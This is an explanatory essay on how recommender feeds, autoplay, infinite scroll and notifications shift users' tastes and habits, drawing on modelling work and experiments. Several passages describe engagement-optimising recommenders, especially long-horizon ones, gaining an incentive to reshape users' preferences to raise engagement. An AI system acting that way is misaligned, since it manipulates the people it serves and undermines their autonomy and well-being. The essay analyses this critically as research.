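# Preference shaping without communication in recommender systems and environment design

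## Changing what people want without telling them anything

A recommender system is software that picks and ranks items for each user from a large pool, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Recommender systems fill social media feeds, arrange products on shopping sites and choose the next song on streaming services. Over time, they can also change what their users want. A canteen that puts salads at the front of the queue may do the same, as may an app that starts the next episode unless the viewer stops it. This is preference shaping without communication, because nobody has to tell the person anything. The usual ways of distinguishing fair persuasion from manipulation fit it poorly because they mostly concern what one party says to another.

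### One user and one feed

Nora, an invented but ordinary user, installs a short-video app in September. She likes cooking and football highlights. The feed also shows her some true crime (narrated accounts of real cases), and she watches a few to the end. By March true crime makes up most of her viewing, and she has come to want it. She looks for it on other apps, and the cooking videos she used to enjoy now bore her a little. In this example, every video she saw was accurate, and its maker was open about what it was. The feed placed some videos ahead of others night after night, without any message that true crime was good or that she ought to watch it.

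The creators wrote and filmed the videos, and anyone can check what they said, but none of them arranged for Nora to see forty such videos in a month. The feed did that through curation, which means selecting and ordering items without authoring them. Real platforms sometimes also commission videos or write captions, but Nora's feed does neither. If the sequence changed her, it did so even though the company that built the feed made none of the videos.

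Nora's case shows what could happen, but not how often it does. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that any recommender will have some influence on its users' preferences, but that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence occurs in practice.

### How the feed picks a video

Nora's feed works roughly like Facebook's short-video feed, as Meta describes it in *Facebook Reels AI system* (updated June 2026). When she opens the app, the system first gathers candidates: videos from accounts she follows, videos similar to those she recently watched, and videos from accounts similar to the ones she follows. *Distributed Equivalent Substitution Training for Large-Scale Recommender Systems* (2019) puts the usual response limit at 100 milliseconds, which is too short to examine the whole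 pool closely, so a quick first pass has to produce a shortlist. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by researchers from universities, platforms and civil society, puts the typical shortlist at a few hundred to a few thousand items, chosen after moderation has removed banned material from the pool. On Reels, a lightweight model then keeps about 10 to 100.

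Models then predict how long Nora would watch each remaining video and how likely she is to finish it, like it, skip it, hide it or ask for fewer videos like it. The inputs include her recent viewing and the number of times other people have watched the video to the end. As *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) explains, engineers train such models on logged interactions across many users, so predictions about Nora also draw on other users' behaviour.

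The system then combines the predictions into one score, typically a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here each p is the predicted probability of one response, and each w is its weight, which people at the company set by deciding how much that response should count. In this invented example, finishing a video has a weight of 1, liking it 2 and hiding it −5. A cooking video with probabilities of 0.50, 0.06 and 0.01 scores 0.50 + 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.57. A true-crime video with 0.62, 0.03 and 0.02 scores 0.62 + 0.06 − 0.10 = 0.58. The true-crime video goes first, although Nora is predicted to be half as likely to like it and twice as likely to hide it. A slightly heavier penalty for hiding would have reversed the order.

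Ranking puts the items with the highest scores at the top. Many systems then re-rank the leading items by comparing them with one another, for instance to keep one topic from filling the screen. This design is common across the industry. X released the code of its feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, and xAI's *X algorithm* describes the same pattern. One model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with posts from followed accounts and from a global pool, and a weighted combination of those predictions gives each post's final score.

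Finally, the system logs what Nora does, and the log becomes training data. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) presents this as a loop from behaviour to data to algorithm to exposure and back to behaviour. Because Nora finished the true-crime video, the system predicts that she is more likely to finish the next one and ranks it higher, which gives her more opportunities to finish such videos. Small early differences can grow this way. But the loop alone could fill her feed with true crime while she still wants exactly what she wanted in September, because the model's estimate of her changes first.

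### Reward, policy and horizon

Some feeds learn over long runs of choices, and their engineers describe them in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number that scores the result of each action, and training adjusts the system to increase the total. In a feed, the reward is usually some measure of engagement, which Stray and colleagues define as behaviour in the normal course of using a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Under this definition, behaviour can count as engagement even if it doesn't actually correlate with value.

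Here, a policy is the rule the system uses to choose what to show next. Carroll and colleagues write it as a function that takes all the lists the user has seen so far and the items she picked from them, and returns the next list, or slate. Two policies can use the same pool of videos and the same predictions and still show Nora quite different videos over a month.

The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps counted when scoring a system's choice. Suppose a shocking clip would hold Nora for ten minutes tonight but put her off the app tomorrow, while a cooking video would hold her for eight minutes on both nights. If each evening is one step, a system with a one-step horizon chooses the clip, by ten minutes to eight. With a two-step horizon, the cooking video scores higher, by sixteen to ten. Engineers call the one-step system myopic. Carroll and colleagues report that recommenders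 have traditionally been myopic, but that optimising for long-term engagement was a growing trend when they wrote. A longer horizon can reduce the incentive to show videos that drive Nora away, but it also counts any future engagement gained by changing her preferences, which gives the system an incentive to change them.

A myopic policy may also change Nora's preferences as a by-product. With either kind of policy, the usual engagement measures don't count the change itself as good or bad. If a feed replaced every taste Nora had in September and she kept watching, it would score well on those measures. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a company choosing a recommender is also choosing how to influence its users, whether or not it means to.

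### Choice, belief, preference and well-being

"The feed changed Nora" could mean several things, the simplest being that it changed her choices. A person offered a different list will often pick something different, even if she hasn't changed at all. A preference is what she is disposed to want or choose, and it persists when the list changes.

Carroll and colleagues use a model that separates a user's preferences from her choices. It represents her preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and each item as another list, x. The value she gets from an item is the sum of the products of matching entries, u_t · x. Her choice depends on both u_t and the slate of items she is shown. With two entries, one for cooking and one for true crime, Nora might have u = (0.7, 0.2) in September and u = (0.4, 0.6) in March. The value to her of a pure cooking video, x = (1, 0), then falls from 0.7 to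 0.4, while that of a pure true-crime video, x = (0, 1), rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Even in September, she would pick true crime from a slate that held nothing else, and a log of that evening would look the same as a log from March. To tell a preference shift from a change of slate, someone would have to offer her the September slate again.

Even that would not be enough, because her beliefs may have changed. She may have learned that one true-crime channel does careful reporting, and picked it because she has always liked good reporting. Or, after many accurate accounts of burglaries, she may have come to think burglary is more common than it is, and watch to protect herself. In both cases she is acting on an old preference and a new belief, so correcting the belief could undo the choice, whereas a changed preference would persist. In practice, changes in belief and preference can reinforce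 each other, and a viewing log is not enough to distinguish them.

Well-being is how well Nora's life goes, including her health, relationships and sense of purpose. Her new taste might give her an absorbing hobby, cost her sleep, or make no difference. Satisfying a strong preference can be bad for a person, and people sometimes come to want what is good for them only after some pushing. The feed could therefore have changed Nora's preferences without harming her, so a lack of harm does not show that her preferences stayed the same.

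Platforms have practical reasons for treating behaviour as a measure of preference. Behavioural data is many orders of magnitude more plentiful than survey answers, and platforms can collect it without asking anyone. But Stray and colleagues point out that behaviour is a poor guide to underlying preference, since people also act from bias, missing information, coercion or lowered expectations. Even the time someone spends on an item can depend on whether it was the first one she clicked. Lerman argues that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements, because they are more frequent and more alike from person to person, so a system trained on prediction will come to favour them. Her paper proposes this mechanism as a framework for research and reports no new experiment to test it.

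Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in the video feed that asks randomly chosen users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Measured against those answers, the company's earlier rules for inferring interest had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that when the rules marked a video as a true interest, the user agreed slightly less than half the time. A model trained on the survey raised precision to 63.2%, and its output is now one of the scores used to rank videos. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%.

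These results come from a company studying its own product, but they do suggest that a feed can follow stated interests more closely without losing engagement. The more important limit here is that the survey records only what a user is interested in now. In March, Nora would truthfully give a true-crime video a 5, but the company couldn't learn from her answer how she developed that interest.

### The tests for fair persuasion

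People have long judged attempts to change someone's mind by message-based criteria: whether what the speaker says is true, whether it offers good reasons, whether the speaker is open about the aim, and whether the speaker appeals to the listener's own judgement. Anthropic, an AI company, gives a recent version in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. It says a model should assert only what it believes to be true and pursue no hidden agenda. The model should influence people through means such as evidence and well-reasoned argument, and respect their right to reach their own conclusions. It may appeal to emotion where the appeal is accurate and relevant. If the model would not be comfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign of manipulation.

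The European Commission uses similar terms in its 2025 guidelines on the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits, which distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarizes lawful persuasion as presenting arguments or information that appeal to reason and emotions while explaining the AI system's objectives and functioning. The legal blog Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that such persuasion is transparent and respects individual autonomy.

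These criteria suit speech between people because an assertion gives the listener a claim to evaluate. Suppose Nora's brother urges her to try a true-crime series, says that the reporting is careful, and mentions that he helped to produce it. She can check the reporting, weigh his reasons, allow for his interest in the series, and say no. If she tries it and comes to love the genre, he has changed her preferences without wronging her. Because the criteria concern only how her preferences changed, anyone can apply them and leave it to Nora to decide whether true crime is good for her. This is much of their appeal in a society where people disagree about how to live.

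The feed led Nora to the same preference without telling her anything. It made no false claims and gave her no bad reasons, but only because it made no claims and gave no reasons at all. Its operator may well publish a page listing the predictions behind the ranking, which is a kind of openness, but that page wouldn't tell Nora that her tastes are likely to change. She was free to scroll past each video, but nobody asked her whether she wanted to become a true-crime viewer. One could say that the feed passed every test, or that there was nothing for the tests to assess.

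Selection is only one way to influence people without telling them anything. Choice architecture (the arrangement of options, defaults and friction around a choice) can influence a person by making some options easier and leaving others out. Repetition can turn a choice into a habit that involves little choosing. The problem is to determine which message-based criteria still make sense when influence works through selection, option sets or habit, and what could replace those that don't.

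## How exposure and option sets change tastes

The simplest way a feed or a menu can change a person's tastes is through repeated exposure, which psychologists studied long before recommender systems existed. People tend to like a thing more after they have encountered it a few times, even if they learn nothing new about it.

### Liking what is familiar

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc tested whether repeated exposure to something is enough to make people like it more. In one experiment, he had students pronounce invented words that he presented as Turkish. Each student saw some words once or twice, others 5, 10 or 25 times, and some not at all. Zajonc then said the words were adjectives and asked the students to guess, on a seven-point scale, whether each meant something good or bad. They guessed better meanings for the words they had seen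 more often. He varied how often each word appeared from student to student, so the result could not be explained by some words sounding more pleasant. Zajonc found the same pattern with Chinese-like characters, and with yearbook photographs of men, where he asked students how much they thought they would like each man. The first few exposures made the most difference.

Later meta-analyses support the effect but show that it has limits. Robert Bornstein pooled more than 200 experiments in 1989 and found a modest average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. The effect was weaker when people saw one item repeatedly than when experimenters mixed several items together. In 2017 Matthew Montoya and colleagues fitted curves to results from 81 articles and found that liking rose with exposure at first, then levelled off and fell.

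Most of these experiments used words, shapes or faces that participants had no feelings about beforehand. They make it plausible that Nora's feed gave her a small push towards a genre she had no view on, but they don't show that exposure can overturn a settled taste. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which reviews research on how preferences form, distinguishes between immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and general values. A liking for a made-up word is closest to an immediate want.

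### Trying things and tiring of them

Repetition matters less when a person is still finding out what she likes. Nora had to watch some true crime to discover whether she enjoyed it, and the feed determined which videos she tried. Suppose the first three true-crime videos were excellent and the only gardening video was dull. She would conclude that she likes true crime and not gardening. She would then skip gardening videos, so she might never find out that she was wrong.

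Choosing can add to this. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected option less. Later work found that this happens most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. A new user choosing among unfamiliar videos is in roughly that position.

Satiation works in the opposite direction, because the more people see of something, the less they want it. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, cite evidence that users quickly get bored when a system recommends very similar items, and they describe the effect of boredom as a negative feedback loop. Satiation is often temporary. Someone who is sick of football highlights in May may want them again in August, so a break helps to distinguish satiation from a lasting change of taste. Satiation doesn't explain why Nora got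 bored of cooking videos, since by March she was watching fewer of them.

### Wanting what is on offer

People also adjust their wants to what they can have. The philosopher Jon Elster called the results adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster meant an unintended process, which he distinguished from deliberately training oneself to want less. He also distinguished it from learning, partly by whether the change reverses when the lost option returns. If Nora loses interest in football after a streaming service drops it, but regains that interest as soon as it comes back, she had adapted to its absence. The return of football should make little difference if she has learned that she prefers cycling.

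Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, give an economic model in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to hold. A person adopts a worldview, which shapes how she judges her experiences, and she favours worldviews that would make her happy with what she is going to do. But she assesses that future partly from the worldview she already has. In the online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues write the value of adopting a new worldview for the next period as

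(1 − λ) × (value of the next action under the new worldview) + λ × (value of that action under the present worldview).

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a low λ describes someone with what the economists call a flexible mindset.

Suppose Nora, as a cooking enthusiast, gets 6 from an evening of cooking videos and 3 from one of true crime. As a true-crime enthusiast, she would get 2 from cooking and 10 from true crime, because the feed has a large supply of good true crime. If she stays as she is, her evening is worth 6. If she changes, it is worth 10(1 − λ) + 3λ, where λ is the weight on her current tastes. With λ = 0.5 this comes to 6.5, so she changes, and with λ = 0.8 it comes to 4.4, so she doesn't.

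The supply of videos affects the outcome. If better cooking videos raised the 6 to a 7, the more flexible Nora would stay a cooking enthusiast too. If the feed removed cooking altogether, staying as she is would leave her with true crime, at a value of 3. Changing would be worth more than that for any λ below 1, so in this model a person who puts any weight on her future worldview adapts to a missing option.

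The appendix considers a case in which one of two worldviews makes a person happier than the other, whatever she does. She can then move to it in steps, first adopting mixtures of the two under which she would still act as she does now.

This theory describes how people might behave, and whether it fits viewers of a feed is an open question. Carroll and colleagues used it to generate the simulated users on whom they tested recommenders. A recommender trained with a long optimisation horizon drove those users' preferences to one spot, and a myopic one did so less. Because the simulation assumes that people choose their preferences in this way, it cannot show that they do.

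### A taste that follows the recommendations

Other models leave out the person's motives and specify only how her taste moves after each item. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a list of numbers p represents a person's preferences and another list q represents an item. Each list has length 1, meaning that its squared entries add up to 1. The person's affinity for the item is p · q, the same sum of products that Carroll and colleagues use for the value of an item. After she consumes item q at time t, her preferences change in two stages:

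p̃ₜ₊₁ = pₜ + η(pₜ · qₜ)qₜ

pₜ₊₁ = p̃ₜ₊₁ / ‖p̃ₜ₊₁‖

The first line moves her preferences towards an item she likes, in proportion to how much she likes it. If she dislikes the item, p · q is negative and her preferences move away from it. The second line divides the new list by its length, which brings the length back to 1. The step size η sets how strongly each item affects her.

Suppose a viewer has preferences (0.8, 0.6), where the first number is for football and the second for cooking. The feed shows her a pure football video, (1, 0), and η is 0.5. Her affinity for it is 0.8, so the first line adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to her football entry and gives (1.2, 0.6). That list has length √1.8, or about 1.342, and dividing by it gives (0.894, 0.447).

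The feed then shows her another football video. Her affinity is now 0.894, so the first line adds 0.447 and gives (1.342, 0.447). The length is √2, or about 1.414, and her preferences become (0.949, 0.316).

Her cooking entry has nearly halved, although she has seen nothing about cooking. This is partly due to how the model calculates tastes. The first line did not change that entry, which fell only when the second line rescaled the list. The model tracks the relative strength of tastes, so one can grow only if others shrink, and it cannot represent a person who simply becomes interested in more things.

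The ratio of cooking to football fell from 0.75 to 0.5 to 0.33. Each football video divides it by 1 + η, here 1.5, so after ten videos it would be about 0.013. Dean and Morgenstern prove that repeatedly recommending one item makes a person's preferences converge on that item if she liked it at all to begin with, and on its opposite if she disliked it. Showing this viewer the opposite of football, (−1, 0), would have moved her towards football by the same amount, because she would have recoiled from it.

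A recommender can therefore get high ratings without being good at finding what people like. In the example, the maximum affinity is 1, and the football videos fall short of it by 0.2, then 0.106, then 0.051. The total shortfall levels off at about 0.4, however long the feed repeats them, because the viewer grows to love the videos. With many users and few items, people who start with varied tastes converge on whichever item is nearest to their initial tastes, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

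A recommender could also keep tastes roughly where they started by drawing at random from a suitable mix of items. Suppose the pool holds the pure football video and a video about cooking for footballers, with entries (0.6, 0.8). If the feed shows the first about 36% of the time and the second about 64%, the pulls cancel on average and the viewer's expected preferences keep pointing in the direction (0.8, 0.6). The paper's guarantee also requires the step size to shrink over time, as it might if people become less impressionable. With a constant step size, each video keeps shifting her preferences a little. The method depends on having suitable items on both sides of her starting taste and on knowing what that taste was.

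### When tastes run away and when they settle

In Dean and Morgenstern's model, users always move towards what they like, so their tastes unsurprisingly narrow. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) allows for other kinds of user. Jiang and colleagues give a person a separate interest level, μ, for each item, and assume that seeing one item doesn't affect her interest in another. They call her interests degenerate if they eventually move arbitrarily far from where they began.

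In the simplest version of the model, each showing of an item changes a user's interest in it from μ to (1 + k)μ + b. If k is 0.1 and b is 0, an interest of 1 grows to 1.1, then 1.21, and so on without limit. If k is −0.5 and b is 1, an interest of 4 falls to 3, then 2.5, then 2.25, and settles at 2. The second case behaves like satiation, since a strong interest weakens with repeated showings. In general, interest settles if k is between −2 and 0, and diverges if k is positive.

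A user's reactions to an item vary from one showing to the next, and Jiang and colleagues show that this randomness makes it harder for her interest to stay stable. Suppose that each showing always has some chance of raising her interest when it is above a certain level, and some chance of lowering it when it is below that level. Then, under mild conditions, if the system keeps showing the item forever, her interest will eventually pass any given limit. This can happen even if the system picks items at random. On this account, the user's reactions cause the drift, and the recommender controls how fast it happens.

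One simulation compared how quickly different recommenders changed a user's interests. The user saw 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps, and her interest in an item changed after each showing according to whether she clicked. With every recommender except one that picked at random, both the items shown and her strongest interests soon narrowed to about five. A recommender given her exact current interests changed them faster than two standard algorithms that had to learn from her clicks, so more accurate prediction can make the narrowing worse. Adding a little randomness to this recommender sped up the change further, because it led to items whose appeal grew faster. Only larger amounts slowed it down. The best remedies found were continued random exploration and a steady supply of new items, so that the system never has to show the same one indefinitely. But an "item" can also be a whole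 category, and a feed that adds new true-crime videos every day can still show the user true crime indefinitely.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use reactions to one item to predict reactions to similar ones. Their model includes such a recommender, which scores each item, converts the score into a predicted probability that the user will like the item, and shows high-scoring items more often. They assume that the user's reaction is always somewhat more extreme than the prediction. The gap is widest for items she moderately likes or dislikes and fades for items she has a firm opinion about.

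In the model by Kalimeris and colleagues, a user of medium sensitivity has a predicted 67% probability of liking an item with a score of 0.7, but her true probability is 83%. The system learns from her response and raises the score, which pushes her true probability above the new prediction, and the cycle repeats. At a score of 2, the prediction is 88% and her true probability is only about half a percentage point higher. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, scores stay constant only for a user with no preferences at all, and any initial preference grows. In simulations that started from real film and song ratings, scores moved towards the extremes, so that users came to like or reject items almost with certainty. This happened faster with more sensitive users, and the recommendations narrowed more when the system concentrated on its top-scoring items. Making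 the system update its estimates of the user more slowly reduced both the drift to extremes and the narrowing.

That proof depends heavily on the assumption about reactions. The model defines the user's taste as the system's prediction plus an extra push in the same direction, which excludes users who get bored or whose tastes stay the same. The paper also reports a three-week trial at Facebook, which measured what users saw and how much they interacted, but not whether their tastes had drifted. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in their own work that a user's interests are hidden, so studying how they drift first requires a good way to measure them. All three models establish that narrowing follows from certain reactions, but experiments are needed to find out how many people react that way and to what kinds of content.

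### Which changes pass through beliefs

If a feed changes what Nora wants by changing what she believes, one can at least ask whether the belief is true. Mere exposure seems to need no belief. In 1980 William Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc showed people irregular octagons several times, for a thousandth of a second each time. They later paired each octagon with a new one. People identified the one they had seen about half the time, no better than guessing, but when asked which they liked better, they chose it about 60% of the time. Some psychologists think that people mistake the ease of taking in a familiar shape for a sign of its quality, which would be a kind of inference, but not one they could state or check. Satiation doesn't need a belief either, since Nora can tire of football without changing her mind about how good the matches are.

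Learning by sampling works through beliefs, including beliefs about oneself. When Nora concludes that she has no interest in gardening, she may be mistaken, even if every video she saw was accurate. A fairer selection of gardening videos could correct her.

Adapting to limited options can change what people believe or what they want. The fox in the fable comes to believe, falsely, that the grapes are sour, and tasting them would correct him. A fox who no longer cared for sweet things would have no false belief to correct. Elster treated these as separate processes and used the term adaptive preference only for a change in the want itself. The theory of chosen preferences combines the two. Nora's move to true crime depends on what she expects to be available, so if the feed made good cooking videos look scarcer than they are, her move would rest on a false expectation. But the worldview she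 ends up with is a way of valuing things, and new information about the supply of cooking videos wouldn't make it false.

Each of the three models of recommendation contains only numbers for how much a person likes each item and a rule for updating those numbers. Because none represents beliefs separately, a rising curve in any of them could reflect a new taste or a new belief, as could Nora's viewing log.

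## How feeds and interfaces build habits

In September, Nora opened the video app when she wanted to see football highlights. By March, she was opening it whenever she reached the bus stop, often before she had thought about watching anything. This is a habit, a learned link between a cue (the bus stop) and a response (opening the app). People form habits by repeating a rewarded action in the same circumstances until the circumstances alone trigger it. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera et al., 2026) describes habitual behaviour as automatic and as persisting even when it conflicts with a person's goals.

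Psychologists test for habit by making the reward unappealing. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then lets it eat its fill and watches whether it still presses. If it does, the lever itself is prompting the response. Nora would show the same kind of habit if she opened the app at the bus stop on a day when she was sick of videos.

### Habit, preference, self-control and addiction

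A habit can exist without any matching preference. Nora's taste for true crime stays with her when she uses other apps, but her habit is tied to the bus stop and might disappear if she started cycling to work. A self-control problem involves a real desire that conflicts with an earlier plan, as when Nora plans to sleep at eleven but then wants one more video. Clinical addiction is more serious than either. Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think* lists its typical symptoms as difficulty controlling use, cravings, withdrawal and continued use despite harm.

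Habits can still contribute to a preference shift. Each time Nora opens the app out of habit, the feed can show her true crime again, and in the models of Dean and Morgenstern and of Jiang and colleagues, each showing can move her tastes. The log also records a habitual visit the same way it records one she wanted to make.

### What the interface adds or removes

Infinite scroll removes the end of the page, so users who once had to request the next page now keep getting new material until they act to stop. In *A Media History of the Infinite Feed*, Guarna describes an early web on which users had to press a refresh button to see anything new. In 1995 the browser company Netscape introduced ways to update a page without that request, and in 1999 Microsoft released a tool that let a page fetch new material and replace only part of itself. Guarna argues that such designs gradually separated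 the flow of information from conscious choice, but his essay is a history and doesn't measure how much longer people scroll as a result.

Autoplay changes what happens when the viewer does nothing. Near the end of a Netflix episode, a button for the next one appears. By default, autoplay starts the next episode after five seconds of inactivity. If autoplay is off, the viewer sees the same button but has to press it to continue.

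*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) assigned 38 regular Netflix users in the United States to turn autoplay off and another 38 to leave it on. The trial lasted 10 to 17 days, and the researchers compared each person's viewing records with those from the previous six months. Before the trial, participants watched about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes. Turning autoplay off cut daily viewing by 21 minutes and sessions by nearly 18 minutes, relative to the group that kept it on. It also added about 24 seconds between programmes.

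Both groups watched more than usual during the trial, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix. The daily figure therefore reflects a smaller rise in one group than the other. The researchers found no clear change in the time between sessions. Autoplay seems to have affected how long people stayed, but the trial gives no good evidence that it affected how soon they came back, which would be the sign of a habit of opening Netflix.

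Beforehand, 95% of participants said they felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. All of them had autoplay on, yet 62% disagreed that they liked programmes to play automatically. Keeping a default is weak evidence of wanting it, especially when some users may not know they can change it.

Notifications add a cue. When Nora's phone buzzes while she is cooking, she has to decide whether to open the app, a decision she would not otherwise have faced. If she usually opens it, the buzz may eventually lead her to do so without much thought. The science news site ScienceBlog, reporting on work by the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, names notifications, boredom and routine as cues for heavy Instagram use. Turning notifications off would remove only the first of these, and the bus stop would still be a cue for Nora.

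Irregular rewards make it harder to find a good moment to leave a feed. Suppose one video in five delights Nora. If it were always every fifth video, she would know when four duller ones came next and could stop there. If each video has its own one-in-five chance, the next is as likely to delight her after four dull videos as after a delightful one. Turner and colleagues suggest that irregular rewards and infinite scroll might make people rely more on habit, but their study tested neither.

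### The comparison with slot machines

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent 15 years studying video slot machines and the people who design and play them. In KIOS's *The surprising origin of 4 features that superglue kids*, she identifies four features that keep gamblers playing and that she later saw in phone apps. Players are alone, so nobody signals them to stop. The game has no natural end, and each round is fast. The machine also keeps giving players almost what they want. Together these features can produce a trance that she calls the machine zone, in which people lose track of time. Some gamblers she met played for 24 or 48 hours.

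The comparison works best for the first three features, which are easy to see in a feed that one person scrolls on a phone. The fourth is more doubtful. Jonathan Morrow, a neuroscientist quoted in the same article, says that apps work out what users want and then withhold it, offering something close instead. But a ranking system of the kind described earlier puts the videos with the highest predicted scores first. Users would still get rewards irregularly because its predictions are often wrong, so irregular rewards do not show that anyone designed the app to withhold what users want.

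The stakes also differ, because a gambler who keeps playing can expect to lose money, while Nora gives time to her feed and sometimes finds a good recipe. Fieldwork among gamblers can't establish how many feed users ever enter a similar trance. Meta and Google dispute that their products are addictive and are appealing verdicts over harm to children.

### Learning from likes

Likes are a reward for posting on social media that researchers can count. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. It applied a theory of how quickly animals press levers for rewards. Pressing takes effort, but waiting delays the next reward, and an animal loses more by waiting when rewards are plentiful. If likes work in the same way, people should post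 sooner when their recent posts have earned more of them.

Lindström and colleagues found that, for about 70% of Instagram users in their analysis, a model in which users learn from likes explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. They then ran an online experiment with 176 people on a mock social media site, where they varied the rate of likes and confirmed that it affected how soon people posted again.

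This is evidence that people learn from rewards, which is different from habit. Someone who posts less when they get fewer likes is still responding to the reward. Turner and colleagues therefore built models that could include both processes and fitted them to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined a part that adjusted the time between posts based on recent likes with a part that repeated the user's usual gap regardless of likes. These models fitted the data better than Lindström and colleagues' model.

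Frequent posters relied more on repetition, but the correlation was weak (about 0.11). Turner and colleagues found no link between reliance on habit and well-being. Their measure of habit is indirect because the data show when people posted and how many likes they got, but not what prompted them or what they were trying to achieve. A steady rhythm might therefore reflect a work schedule or a lasting enjoyment of posting rather than habit. Neither study covers people who only watch, as Nora does.

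### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran an experiment to test separately for habit and self-control problems. In the spring and summer of 2020, they installed a tracking app on the Android phones of about 2,000 American adults to measure time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants initially averaged 153 minutes a day on these combined.

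To test for habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. During those weeks, this group used the six apps 56 minutes a day less than the people without the offer, a drop of 39%. The group still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

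The economists explain this persistence with a stock of habit that past use builds up:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here x is use in one period, s is the stock at the start of it, and ρ is the share that carries over. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and someone steadily uses the apps for 2 hours a day and has a stock of 2. If she stops for one period, her stock falls to 0.5 × (2 + 0) = 1. If she goes straight back to 2 hours, it recovers to 1.5 and then to 1.75. In the full model she would not go straight back, because a smaller stock makes each hour of use less attractive.

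Habit in this sense is a preference shift, since past use changes how much a person wants to use the apps now. Habit in the psychological sense doesn't require a change in what the person wants. The bonus experiment cannot distinguish between these two kinds of habit. Participants may have used the apps less afterwards because old cues no longer prompted them, because they wanted the apps less, or because they had found something better to do.

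Participants expected the effect to last and predicted its size quite well, but they hardly acted on that knowledge. Allcott and colleagues announced the bonus three weeks in advance, and someone who took full account of habit would have started cutting down at once to make the later cuts easier. Participants reduced their use by only about 5 minutes a day in those weeks, or 12% of what the model predicts for such a person.

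To test for self-control problems, the economists gave a randomly chosen 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Nobody paid them to use it. The tool warned them five minutes and one minute before time ran out, so its notifications were cues to stop. Access to the tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, though about half the time saved went to other apps on the same phone. In the final three weeks, 78% of the group still had limits tight enough to matter. People whose behaviour already matched their plans would have little reason to restrict themselves.

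Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use of the six apps, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the measured effect of the limits because, in their model, giving in to temptation also builds a habit that increases later use. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habit fades. The participants were also volunteers studied in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic, and 88% of them said the pandemic had increased their phone use.

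### The dispute over the word addiction

Allcott and colleagues define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. By that definition, someone who scrolls twenty minutes longer than she meant to each evening is mildly addicted, even if she has no cravings and comes to no harm. Clinicians use the word more narrowly. *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* notes that neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the DSM-5-TR and the ICD-11, defines social media addiction as a disorder.

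Anderson and Wood argue in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025) that many Instagram users mistake a strong habit for addiction. Their two studies covered 1,204 American adults, and the first surveyed 380 Instagram users, according to Nautilus' *You May Not Need to Slow Your Scroll*. People believed they were addicted much more often than their reported symptoms justified. Anderson and Wood also think the label is harmful. Nature Asia (2025) reports that it may lead people to see their own use more negatively, and links it to people blaming themselves and the platform more.

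In the Digital Addiction experiment, the share of participants who appear addicted depends heavily on the threshold used. At the start, 41% said they often or always experienced at least one of nine signs of relapse, withdrawal or conflict. But on average only 11% reported each sign that often, and clinicians look for a cluster of symptoms. The psychologists and the economists are largely measuring different things, since lapses of self-control could account for a large share of everyone's screen time even if few people have a clinical condition.

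The distinction between habit and addiction affects what might help. Someone with a habit can change the cues, make the app harder to open or build a different routine, whereas an addiction may need treatment. The distinction is less useful for judging the app's design, because a company can build a strong habit in people who never become addicted.

### When longer sessions make users worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as having an impulsive self and a deliberative self. If the video on screen appeals to the impulsive self, the user watches another. Otherwise, the deliberative self decides whether to stay. The deliberative self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the time the impulsive self is likely to waste.

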